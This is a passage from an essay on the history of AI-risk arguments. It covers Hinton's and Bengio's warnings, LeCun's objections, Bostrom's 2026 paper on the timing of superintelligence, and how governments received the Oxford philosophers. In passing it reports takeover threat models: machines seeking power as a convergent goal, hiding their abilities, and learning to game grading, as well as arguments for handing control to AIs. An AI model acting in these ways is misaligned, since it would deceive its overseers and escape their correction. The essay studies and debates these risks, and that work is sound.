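He criticises total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, whether humans or other beings have it. If AIs could feel pleasure, and could get more of it than people from the same electricity, then under this theory that would be a reason to give them the electricity. Philosophers have long objected to utilitarianism by imagining a being like this, called a "utility monster".

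The essay's central text is "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who use the term "super-beneficiaries" for beings that get much more wellbeing than people from the same resources. They discuss a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99 per cent of resources and people receive the rest. Suppose that AIs get a thousand times as much wellbeing as people from the same resources, and that total wellbeing is 1 if people keep everything.

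| Who gets the resources | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|
| People get everything | 1 |
| AIs get 99.99%, people get 0.01% | 999.9 |
| AIs get everything | 1,000 |

A total utilitarian, then, would give up almost no value by preserving humanity, but would also see almost no loss in its extinction. Hendrycks objects to treating extinction as so small a loss. He argues that nobody can guarantee the compromise, and that someone with this view who had to choose between human survival and a vast population of happy AIs would probably choose the AIs.

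Hendrycks makes the compromise sound worse than it is. Shulman and Bostrom proposed it because people with ordinary human preferences might welcome it too. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, 0.01 per cent of it would be a hundred times what people have today. Bostrom has also recommended looking for ways for humans and digital minds to flourish together. But the share would be worth having only if people could defend it, and with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources they would depend on the goodwill of the AIs.

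Hendrycks also draws on other philosophers. He cites Peter Singer's praise for a doctor who thought it a failure of empathy to love his own daughter more than other children. He quotes Torres, Gebru's co-author, to describe longtermism. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", which directly supports Hendrycks's case. Tom Davidson's remark that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover" supports it less because, as Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI with a single human dictator.

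The evidence about AI companies is thinner. Hendrycks notes that Dario Amodei once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, a founder of effective altruist organisations, and that Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's models, was once married to William MacAskill. These facts only establish personal connections, and Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction. He also cites Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and a further 5 per cent because they think AI will be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, which a survey could test.

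The essay's bluntest acceptance of extinction comes from Rich Sutton, an ML researcher and pioneer of reinforcement learning. He said that if people were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their extinction "would be OK". Hendrycks classes Sutton with the accelerationists, who value intelligence more than happiness, so researchers did not need utilitarian philosophers to reach this conclusion.

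Few ML researchers have answered the essay in detail. The replies in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, come from people who are not known to work in ML. One commenter wrote that a utilitarian can favour human survival because AIs may feel nothing or may suffer. Doubt about whether AIs feel anything does not justify that preference by itself, because in the example above, a gamble on happy AIs has a higher expected value than a world that people keep for themselves whenever the chance of success exceeds 0.1 per cent. The possibility of suffering is a stronger reason for caution. If AIs were as likely to be miserable as happy, the expected gain would be zero.

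Utilitarians also have a reason to wait. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who accepted that would be unlikely to hand over the world before finding out whether AIs can be happy. Another commenter argued that a machine with the wrong goals would not maximise anyone's wellbeing, so even a person who wanted AIs to inherit the world would have to solve alignment first. These replies give utilitarians good reasons to oppose a reckless handover, but they don't address Hendrycks's worry about a careful one, made after someone has established that the AIs are happy.

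The same commenter who defended utilitarians complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality is wrong because he dislikes a conclusion it leads to, and argued that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, a theory that weights each being's wellbeing by how closely that being is connected to the decision-maker. It lets people favour humanity over AIs, much as parents favour their own children. But one critic in the thread reports that the theory's own paper gives the family dog about three-quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

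## Hinton and Bengio become the public face of AI risk after 2023

In 2015 Bostrom gave a talk at the Royal Society in London to a hall full of people who built AI systems. One of them objected that people couldn't control even basic computer worms. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom admitted to some frustration. Bostrom complained that some people thought the problem was hopeless and others thought it would solve itself, and that either belief excused them from doing anything.

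Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for four decades and was then at Google, gave the keynote. He told Bostrom afterwards that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070 and was "in the camp that is hopeless", by which he meant that governments would use the technology to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

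Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control such a machine, and Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. A baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond, he said, but otherwise less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. So he already accepted the part of Bostrom's argument that many of his colleagues rejected, though he did not yet think it urgent.

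### Hinton leaves Google

The New York Times broke the news of Hinton's resignation at the start of May 2023 in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023), which described him as joining many other critics who thought AI companies were racing toward danger. Fortune (2023) reported that he had resigned specifically to share his concerns. But Hinton, who was 75 when he resigned, later told the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he had left because he was old and had used the occasion to give a warning.

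Hinton changed his mind about AI while trying to make it use less energy. A brain runs on about 12 watts, while ChatGPT by one estimate used a gigawatt-hour a day. He wanted cheap analogue hardware that would learn to exploit its own physical quirks, an approach he outlined in a Cambridge lecture on 25 May, according to CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Such machines can't directly copy what others have learned, because their quirks differ, so knowledge passes between them slowly, as it does between people. But thousands of identical copies of a digital model can each train on different data and then pool what they have learned. Hinton told Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* that he had believed for about fifty years that the brain was superior, and "suddenly decided I was wrong".

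A rough calculation shows the size of the advantage. Hinton put the number of connections in ChatGPT at about a trillion, which would take 16 trillion bits to store at 16 bits each. Human speech carries about 39 bits a second, so reading the network aloud would take some 13,000 years. A fast data-centre link, at 100 billion bits a second, would transfer it in less than three minutes. This comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, because a good teacher conveys an idea without reciting every connection in their brain. Neil Lawrence had started from the same contrast in 2016 and concluded that machines might never develop people's social intelligence, whereas Hinton concluded that they would overtake people.

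The behaviour of new models also influenced Hinton. He had long treated explaining why a joke is funny as a test of understanding. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding* quotes him as saying that Google's chatbots passed this test before OpenAI's did. He was also struck that ChatGPT knew so much with roughly a hundredth of the brain's connections.

Hinton credits Roger Grosse, an ML researcher at the University of Toronto, with encouraging him to speak out. *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?* (Lambert, 2023) reports that Hinton emailed Grosse in February 2023 to say there was a good chance of AI ending humanity within twenty years. In a 2025 podcast (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), Hinton said that other people had recognised the danger twenty years earlier and that he had been slow. He did not name them. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky are obvious candidates,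 but Hinton mentioned Yudkowsky only once in that part of the conversation, to call his certainty of doom extreme.

Lambert asked why the prospect of such machines in 2070 had not been alarming enough. Hinton answered that people care much more about what will happen in their children's lifetimes. This doesn't quite explain it, since he adopted his children in the 1990s and they could well be alive in 2070. But he was honest about how little a sound argument can matter when its conclusion seems fifty years away.

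### Bengio's account

Yoshua Bengio described his change of mind in more detail, and his account is the best evidence on whether researchers needed to hear the argument from a fellow researcher. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that he read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published. He understood the argument intellectually, and it made him more aware of the danger, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course. He expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries and was content to let other people study safety.

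When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found plenty, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 reasoned better, apparently without any fundamental change in design. He had been working for two years on a method that might supply the reasoning these models lacked, so he had particular reason to think the gap might close soon. His estimate of the time until human-level AI fell from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20.

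Russell had the credentials that Bostrom lacked, and Bengio respected him enough to review and endorse his book. Bengio therefore had a suitable messenger by 2019, but he needed a machine to make the argument feel relevant to his own work. He also mentions a grandchild, then 20 months old, and admits that researchers find it painful to think that their life's work may be destructive. A BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, though he says he never used the word.

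In May 2023, Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* set out his reasoning as numbered hypotheses, definitions and claims, a form familiar to philosophers. He argued that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a machine. A computer with human learning ability would surpass people because it can copy itself and read far more. People already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so somebody could build a superintelligent system that does so. If its goals did not strictly include human wellbeing, the system could do catastrophic harm. Bengio claimed only that somebody could build such a system, not that anyone will.

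Bengio's references include a paper on safe question-answering machines co-written by Stuart Armstrong, one of the first technical researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Bengio mentions Bostrom only in connection with a 2019 paper on whether governments might need to watch everyone to prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom had examined that option without recommending it outright. Bengio rejected it, arguing that a government with such power would mostly protect itself.

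### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, Dan Hendrycks's organisation, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Obsolete notes that Hinton and Bengio led the signatories, followed by the heads of OpenAI and other leading laboratories. More than 100 professors signed, as did Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the 2009 Asilomar panel that played down such fears. The philosophers David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer also signed, but were listed well below the computer scientists.

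The 2015 open letter had attracted a broad range of researchers by leaving out extinction. The 2023 statement was almost entirely about extinction, but its single sentence avoided other disagreements by not saying how AI might cause extinction, how likely this was or what anyone should do. Someone afraid of terrorists using AI to design a virus could sign it alongside someone afraid of Bostrom's power-seeking machine. Fortune (2023) described the statement as a call for urgent regulation, although it does not mention regulation.

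Jeff Clune, an ML researcher at the University of British Columbia, called Hinton's warning a "thunderclap" and told Toronto Life that people take notice when someone changes sides. A commenter in a LessWrong thread, *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?*, argued that people had dismissed earlier worriers as nerds who thought AI was magic or as salesmen inflating their investments, and that neither insult fitted Hinton well, though he presumably owned some Google shares. Hinton also seems to think that the messenger matters. When he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, he told Nobel Prize Outreach (*Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024) that he hoped the prize would make people take his fears more seriously.

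That probably persuaded journalists and politicians, but there is little sign that it persuaded ML researchers. Katja Grace's 2022 survey had already found plenty of concern among ML authors, although Toronto Life wrote that few AI experts had taken the danger seriously before Hinton spoke. Grace's 2023 survey, conducted some months after Hinton's warning and the statement, found no increase. The later survey drew on more conferences, but a large effect should still have been visible.

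### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. None of the four speakers was a philosopher. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell.

Bengio argued that machines might soon exceed people and that nobody knew how to make them safe, while Tegmark pressed the other side to explain why the risk was negligible. Mitchell answered that a machine intelligent enough to destroy humanity would also understand that nobody had asked it to. She added that talk of extinction distracted from harm AI was already doing. LeCun said engineers would make AI safe by improving it step by step, as they had done with jet engines. The two sides also disagreed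 about how probable a disaster must be before it counts as a threat, so they were partly arguing about the wording of the motion.

Two Turing laureates argued opposite sides, but audience support for the motion fell only from 67 per cent before the debate to 64 per cent afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won because the rules reward the side that gains votes. The result is no guide to opinion among ML researchers, since the audience was made up of people who had bought tickets in Toronto.

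Two days later Bengio published *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a long set of answers to sceptics. One of the objections it answers is that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it", which is nearly word for word what LeCun had told the BBC that month. Bengio replied that people may not realise a system is unsafe, or may build it anyway. The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb had considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere.

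The FAQ also asks readers to estimate four probabilities. *A* is the chance that a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI within ten years. If that happens, *B* is the chance that someone deliberately tells one to do something catastrophic, and *C* is the chance that someone makes one dangerous by mistake. *D* is the chance that existing defences would then protect us. The overall risk is

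*A* × (1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*)

Someone who answers 50 per cent to the first three and 80 per cent to the last gets a risk of 7.5 per cent. If they raise only *D*, to 99 per cent, the risk drops below 0.4 per cent. The formula helps locate the disagreement, though it doesn't make the guesses better. LeCun would give a low answer to *A* and a very high one to *D*, and could accept that some people would misuse the machines.

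### LeCun's case

LeCun thought language models were "missing something big". Babies and animals learn how the physical world works by living in it, and he doubted that a system could learn this from text. In a podcast in early 2022, he said everyone knows that an object on a table moves when you push the table, but no text explains this, so even a far more advanced language model would never learn it. Before the end of that year, ChatGPT could correctly say what happens to the object. Hinton also found the general principle unconvincing, and told Lambert it was "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who cannot act on black holes.

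LeCun also had a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e*, the chance of error per token, is 1 per cent, the formula gives an answer of 100 tokens a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 1,000 tokens almost none. Long chains of reasoning would therefore almost always fail. But the formula assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, and models can notice a mistake and go back. Later models became better at hard problems by writing much longer chains of reasoning before they answered, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

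LeCun's alternative is a machine that learns a model of the world and plans by searching for actions that achieve its objective while satisfying built-in safety constraints. He argued that such a machine could not break the constraints, because it would have no other way of choosing what to do. This proposal is more concrete than most of what the field had offered. But somebody would still have to write constraints that cover everything people care about, the problem Russell raised when they argued about it in 2019. The proposal also would not make the systems that companies now sell any safer. LeCun's 2023 slides described language models as uncontrollable, so his optimism depends on the industry abandoning them.

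He also had political objections. He thought the leaders of large AI companies were frightening governments into rules that would shut out competitors and freely available models. He saw control of AI by a few companies as the more realistic danger. Bengio also worried about concentrated power but thought the most capable models were too dangerous to release to everyone.

LeCun was sceptical of Hinton's authority on AI risk. He pointed out that Hinton had been "totally wrong" about the effect of AI on jobs, and wrote that "Geoff only started thinking about these things a couple of months ago". The Royal Society conversation shows that this was not quite true. Researchers had criticised Bostrom for knowing too little about the technology, whereas LeCun criticised Hinton, who had helped to invent it, for being new to the risks. LeCun was right that building a technology doesn't make someone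 good at forecasting it, but his own example of the table also shows this.

In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) disputes another of LeCun's premises, that researchers understand their models well enough to avoid large, harmful surprises. Wright replies that several important abilities surprised the models' developers. GPT-3 correctly answered 40 per cent of a set of questions about other people's beliefs, and GPT-4 answered 95 per cent, although nobody had designed it to. Such tests can overstate what a model understands, because versions of the questions appear in its training text. But Wright needs to show only that developers did not foresee the result. LeCun has since left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to build his kind of machine at his own company.

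### What the laureates kept from Bostrom

Neither Hinton nor Bengio presented himself as defending *Superintelligence*, but they repeated much of its argument.

| Bostrom's claim | Hinton and Bengio in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Machines could surpass people this century | Kept, with a much earlier date of 5 to 20 years |
| Machines may improve themselves explosively | Mentioned, but they relied more on fast copying and sharing of knowledge |
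| Intelligence does not guarantee good goals | Kept. Bengio noted that researchers routinely give learning machines new goals |
| Almost any goal makes power useful | Kept, and central for both |
| A machine may hide its abilities | Kept by Hinton, who thought it might pretend to be less clever |
| Extinction would cost trillions of future lives | Dropped. They spoke of children, grandchildren and people alive today |

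Hinton's argument about power is almost the same as Bostrom's. "There's a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control," he says in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023). He explained the idea to Toronto Life using the example of a general who orders soldiers to defeat the enemy and leaves them to work out where to point their guns. Bengio called survival, power and knowledge "convergent" goals, the term safety researchers use.

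Bengio gave more attention than Bostrom had to people who would misuse AI on purpose. He argued that one genocidal person with the right recipe would be enough to cause a catastrophe. He also compared a misaligned machine to a corporation that maximises profit within the law and lobbies to change the law, an example that needs no speculation about future technology. As a remedy, he preferred a machine with no goals that would only answer questions truthfully. Bostrom had doubted in 2015 that this would be safer, and Bengio conceded part of the difficulty. Auto-GPT, a program built around OpenAI's models, showed how easily someone could turn a question-answering system into one that acts.

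Leaving out the trillions of future people removed the premise that Boaz Barak and Vaden Masrani had found hardest to accept, and it barely weakened the argument.

### The philosophers after FHI

FHI closed less than a year after Hinton's resignation made AI risk front-page news, and Bostrom left the university. FHI's members attributed the closure to a long administrative conflict with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty's hiring freeze began more than two years before Bostrom's old email came to light, so the email can't have started the conflict, though it probably made it worse. Nothing suggests that ML researchers' hostility contributed to the closure.

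By then AI companies were employing philosophers. Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind works on the values that AI systems should follow, and Amanda Askell leads Anthropic's work on the character of its model, Claude. Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025. Three years earlier, Gates and Burns had shown ML researchers eight introductions to AI risk, and the researchers liked his talk on power-seeking AI least. When he joined, Carlsmith said the technology that AI companies were building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future.

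Askell was the main author, and Carlsmith wrote substantial parts, of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, a long description of how the company wants Claude to think and behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI, even when Claude is confident that it is right. In the off-switch model that Russell helped to develop, a machine that is sure of its judgement has no reason to defer. Anthropic tries to make deference a value in its own right rather than something the machine works out for itself. Philosophers are now writing part of the material that engineers use to train models, though experiments are needed to show whether this training produces a model that defers under pressure.

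Philosophers who join these companies gain influence but lose some independence. Critics can no longer call Carlsmith an outsider to the field, but they can object that his employer profits from the technology he warns about.

### Bostrom on waiting too long

In early 2026 Bostrom published "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", which surprised readers who knew him only for his warnings about AI. He argued that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die, mostly of ageing, and a superintelligence might find a cure.

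His simplest calculation compares life expectancies. Suppose people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that with ageing cured they would live another 1,400. If *p* is the chance that the machine kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *p* below about 97 per cent. Almost all the work is done by the 1,400 years, as other values show.

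| Average years left if the machine succeeds | Highest risk at which building it lengthens the average life |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 50 | 20% |

The calculation so far leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the machine safer. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If the risk is 20 per cent today, waiting a year is worthwhile on these assumptions only if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Halving the risk to 10 per cent would justify a pause of up to about fifteen years, but a pause that didn't lower the risk would only lead to more deaths. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to move quickly until the machine is nearly ready and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

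The paper counts only people who are already alive. In 2003 Bostrom had counted everyone who might ever live, which is how he could justify a delay of millions of years. The two results are consistent because they concern different questions, but they support very different policies. He did not claim that the newer result was the whole truth. People may also care whether humanity survives for reasons unrelated to how long they personally live, which this calculation leaves out.

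He had already expressed this enthusiasm at the Royal Society in 2015, when he told the audience it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. Many of the engineers who thought he opposed their work had missed this part of his view.

By late 2026 some of the most alarming warnings were coming from ML researchers. Paul Christiano, speaking at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to "'Sock puppets'" (Forbes Australia, November 2026). He argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. In his essay "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (October 2026), Bengio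 had urged staff who cared about safety to leave the leading laboratories.

These warnings conflict with Bostrom's paper less than their tone suggests. Under his model, a pause of several years would also be justified if researchers could use the time to reduce a large risk substantially. Bengio and Christiano worry more about what happens without that work, while Bostrom worries more about a delay that continues after it stops being useful. They disagree about how much a year of waiting would improve safety, which neither philosophical argument nor scientific reputation can settle.

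Hinton said on the Big Technology podcast that he had become more optimistic about designing AI systems that "care about us". He had mentioned this exception to Khatchadourian in 2015, using the example of a baby who controls its mother.

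## How governments received the Oxford philosophers

Bostrom gave evidence to a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, on 22 July 2014, twelve days before Elon Musk's tweet about *Superintelligence*. The Digital Skills Committee's *Oral evidence transcript* (2015) lists him alongside managers from a national computing centre and a government innovation agency. A month later he spoke to a presidential bioethics commission in Washington. According to IEET's *Nick Bostrom Testifies on Cognitive Enhancement for Obama BRAIN Initiative* (2014), he was one of four witnesses on ways of improving people's thinking, and he asked whether these would widen existing inequalities. Khatchadourian mentions a presidential commission among the places where Bostrom relayed "his technological omens". If this was the commission, the omens he relayed there were not about AI.

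So officials wanted Bostrom's advice early and on several subjects. But an invitation is weak evidence of influence, because a committee can listen to a witness and then ignore them, and a government can borrow a phrase without changing what it does. The table lists six occasions when Bostrom or his institute, FHI, advised American or British politicians and officials.

| Date | Body | Contribution | Subject |
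|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | House of Lords Digital Skills Committee | Bostrom in person | Digital skills |
| August 2014 | US presidential bioethics commission | Bostrom in person | Cognitive enhancement |
| May 2016 | House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | FHI in writing, with three other groups | Robotics and AI |
| Summer 2016 | White House science office | Bostrom in writing | AI |
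| July 2017 | Two informal groups of British MPs and peers | Bostrom in person | Making AI safe |
| October 2017 | House of Lords Select Committee on AI | Bostrom in person, FHI in writing | AI over the next decade |

### The White House report of October 2016

In June 2016 the White House science office asked the public how the government should prepare for AI and received 161 replies. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints parts of several. Bostrom recommended four research topics that he called "shovel ready". Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, also appeared in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The other two were interruptibility (removing a system's incentive to resist being stopped) and value learning (inferring what people want without asking them, even though they don't always act rationally).

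Bostrom said work on the topics would help with long-term concerns, but he described them as problems with learning algorithms and cited recent technical papers, including a joint paper from FHI and Google DeepMind.

Professional bodies told the White House to be wary of Bostrom's book. Stephen Smith, replying for AAAI, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom presented it, and that "prominent individuals from non-AI disciplines" had reinforced the idea in the media. Smith wanted policymakers to hear more about "the real science of AI". Sven Koenig, for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, complained that the media featured "the opinions of celebrity non-experts". Yet Smith's practical requests were close to Bostrom's. He asked the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and to consider limiting the speed and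 scale of automated decisions where people needed to stay in control.

In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council published the government's conclusions in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing risks to security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

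Nobody has to estimate how likely the danger is if the best policy is the same whether or not the danger is real. That was a reasonable position in 2016, when the proposals, including Bostrom's four topics, were mostly for research that would be useful anyway. It no longer holds once someone proposes a measure with serious drawbacks, such as delaying powerful systems, which is worthwhile only if the danger is real. It also rests on the assumption that there will be time to change course later. President Obama made that assumption openly in an interview with Wired, where he said that if general AI began to appear over "three decades, five decades", later generations would see it coming and work out what to do. Bostrom had argued that the last steps might be quick and that a capable machine might hide what it could do.

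The council did use FHI's research, some of which supported the sceptics. It quoted the overall result of Müller and Bostrom's survey, an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, without mentioning that the sample was lopsided. As a reason to distrust forecasts, it cited a review co-written by Stuart Armstrong of FHI, which found that most of 95 old predictions had put general AI about twenty years away.

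MIRI, which shared Bostrom's worries, called the report "very promising" because it acknowledged the debate and recommended long-term research. Oren Etzioni also liked it, and wrote in his response to Dafoe and Russell that it had partly eased his concern about the media misrepresenting the implications of Bostrom's work. He didn't say which passage had reassured him, but he had presumably hoped that the government would read the warnings and decline to base policy on them.

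American defence specialists had a similar reaction to the book. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a review for a US Air Force journal, Berke thought the book gave both sides of the debate a vocabulary they needed, but concluded that one could see how hard it was to make digital tools safe without imagining a doomsday. When the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held a hearing on general AI, its witnesses were two AI researchers, a co-founder of OpenAI and the chief scientist of the government's audit office.

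### Bostrom before the House of Lords

British politicians gave Bostrom more of their time. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* records a meeting in July 2017 at which he spoke with Edward Felten, a computer scientist who had co-chaired the group that drafted the White House report, and Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath. On 10 October he testified at the first hearing of the Lords' committee on AI, with the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge. UK Parliament's *Do we know enough about AI?* (2017) called all three "experts in the field", though many ML researchers would have disputed that description of Bostrom.

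The chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, asked about opportunities and risks over the coming decade. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Bostrom began with basic research, better search engines and self-driving cars, then mentioned surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nobody asked him about human extinction. Hall remarked that most of his examples were "pretty negative", but Bostrom was less worried than she was about jobs, and thought other economic changes might matter more than AI over ten years. Wooldridge opposed a general law on AI. Bostrom agreed when asked, and added that the field should start committing to using advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity.

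Lord Giddens, a sociologist, asked whether a machine that only manipulates symbols could ever understand what they mean. Hall called the question "quite philosophical" and Wooldridge passed it to Bostrom, who answered by describing neural networks. He said that older programs might use the letter A to stand for an apple but could not recognise one. A modern network, he explained, learns its representation of apples from pictures, and a robot could connect that representation to its own movements. The answer was technically competent, and neither Hall nor Wooldridge, both computer scientists, corrected it.

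In *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, Wooldridge recalls wanting to dispel "some of the crazier ideas circulating". He singled out the idea that conscious machines were imminent, which Bostrom had not claimed. Bryson (2018) responded to Bostrom more directly, complaining in a blog post that he "was gifted the slot after mine" at an event where both had spoken, and listing two things she would have corrected if she had followed him. She thought it best to see AI as changing gradually, even if the progress consists of many sudden steps.

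The Lords committee heard from Bostrom, but its April 2018 report set superintelligence aside to concentrate on more ordinary risks, much as Wooldridge would have advised. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* called this choice short-sighted.

### Ord and the language of future generations

Toby Ord more visibly influenced the language officials used. His biography lists advice to the UK Prime Minister's Office and the World Health Organization, but not what he recommended or whether anyone acted on it. In 2020 the UN's *Human Development Report* included a short essay by Ord on existential risks.

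On 22 September 2021 the British prime minister quoted Ord to the UN General Assembly. Johnson (2021), in *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, began with the fossil record, which suggests that a typical mammalian species lasts about a million years. Humanity has existed for about 200,000 years. If those million years were a human life of eighty years, humanity would now be sixteen, which is, in Ord's words, "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble".

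Boris Johnson used the comparison to argue for action on climate change, which Ord considered a hundred times less likely than AI to ruin humanity's future. Someone in the prime minister's office had probably read Ord, but the speech is poor evidence that the government shared his priorities.

The UK also published a National AI Strategy the same day, which promised to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. "Aligned" is the safety researchers' term, and its use in a document mostly about investment and skills suggests that people who knew their arguments had helped write it or had advised those who did. The strategy proposed no restrictions to address that risk.

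Earlier that month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had published *Our Common Agenda*, which called for more work to identify "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks" and proposed a UN envoy for future generations. In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. The Oxford philosophers do not deserve credit for all of this, because the UN's best-known definition of sustainable development, from 1987, already referred to the needs of future generations, long before anyone used the word "longtermism". The phrase "existential risk" is better evidence of their influence, because Bostrom did much to establish it, but politicians also use "existential" loosely for any very serious threat.

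### Why officials were an easier audience

Governments routinely prepare for disasters that will probably not happen in any given year. They stockpile vaccines, build flood defences and rehearse for nuclear accidents. As part of this work, the Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning invited a researcher from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to discuss technological threats. A small chance of catastrophe from AI is a familiar kind of problem for people who plan for emergencies. Many ML researchers instead took the claim that AI might cause a catastrophe as a prediction about machines like the ones they built, and it didn't match what they saw in the laboratory.

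Officials also had less at stake than researchers, who might have had to change research topics or doubt the value of their careers if they accepted Bostrom's argument. A member of the House of Lords who accepted it could respond by asking another question. Few politicians could check a technical claim themselves, so their courtesy is weak evidence that the claim was right.

British politicians in particular were used to taking advice from philosophers on science. The philosopher Mary Warnock led the inquiry that shaped the UK's 1990 law on embryo research. Viscount Ridley mentioned her report at the 2017 hearing and asked whether Britain could attract AI companies by settling the ethics early, as it had with embryology. Bostrom answered "Not exactly", because he didn't think anyone could work out all the ethics of AI in advance.

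But officials differed less from ML researchers than the list of invitations suggests. Both the White House in 2016 and the Lords in 2018 sided with the computer scientists who thought superintelligence too remote to guide policy. Officials were willing to hear Bostrom even though he was a philosopher, but he won little agreement from them.

### An investor who liked the book

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, read *Superintelligence* and posted his notes online as *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*. He found the case for an intelligence explosion convincing and recommended the book. He was struck by Bostrom's warning that the most careful project would probably not win a race to build superintelligent machines, and he thought "move fast and break things" a bad motto for something so powerful. He found Bostrom's example of a machine that never stops checking its paperclips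 "hilarious", though Neil Lawrence had objected to it.

In June 2023 the UK government put Hogarth in charge of a new AI taskforce with £100 million to spend. He and Lawrence gave evidence together on 12 September, as recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Hogarth told the peers that the computing power used for the largest models had grown 100 million times in a decade, or about sixfold a year. He thought it might grow another million times in the next decade, or about fourfold a year. He worried that companies were "marking their own homework" on safety. When he arrived, the responsible department had one person with a background in ML, who had dropped out of a doctorate to advise the minister, and eleven weeks later he had ten specialists.

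Hogarth spoke about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and did not use Bostrom's arguments to justify any of this. His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. His notes show that a philosopher's book had impressed him before he took the job, but not that it changed how he ran the taskforce. By 2023, many scientists could have given him the same worries.

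Baroness Harding objected that the board had no ethicist, pointed out that Warnock had been "a philosopher, not a biologist", and said the taskforce seemed to contain only one discipline. Hogarth asked for patience and said he had started with the most urgent security risks. Researchers had earlier made the opposite complaint, that the government listened to outsiders.

Lawrence supported bringing expertise into government but wondered why the defence ministry was not doing the security work. He still rejected the idea of a universal intelligence that could dominate every other kind, but he told the peers that the three most important lectures on AI he had ever heard were by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, on the subject of trust.

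Other complaints were more about the subject than the speakers. The same Lords committee later concluded that the government was focusing too much on a narrow view of AI safety and needed to pay more attention to opportunities and competition, according to Decision Marketing's *Govt’s AI apocalypse fears ‘put UK tech goldrush at risk’*.

### Bletchley and the scientists' report

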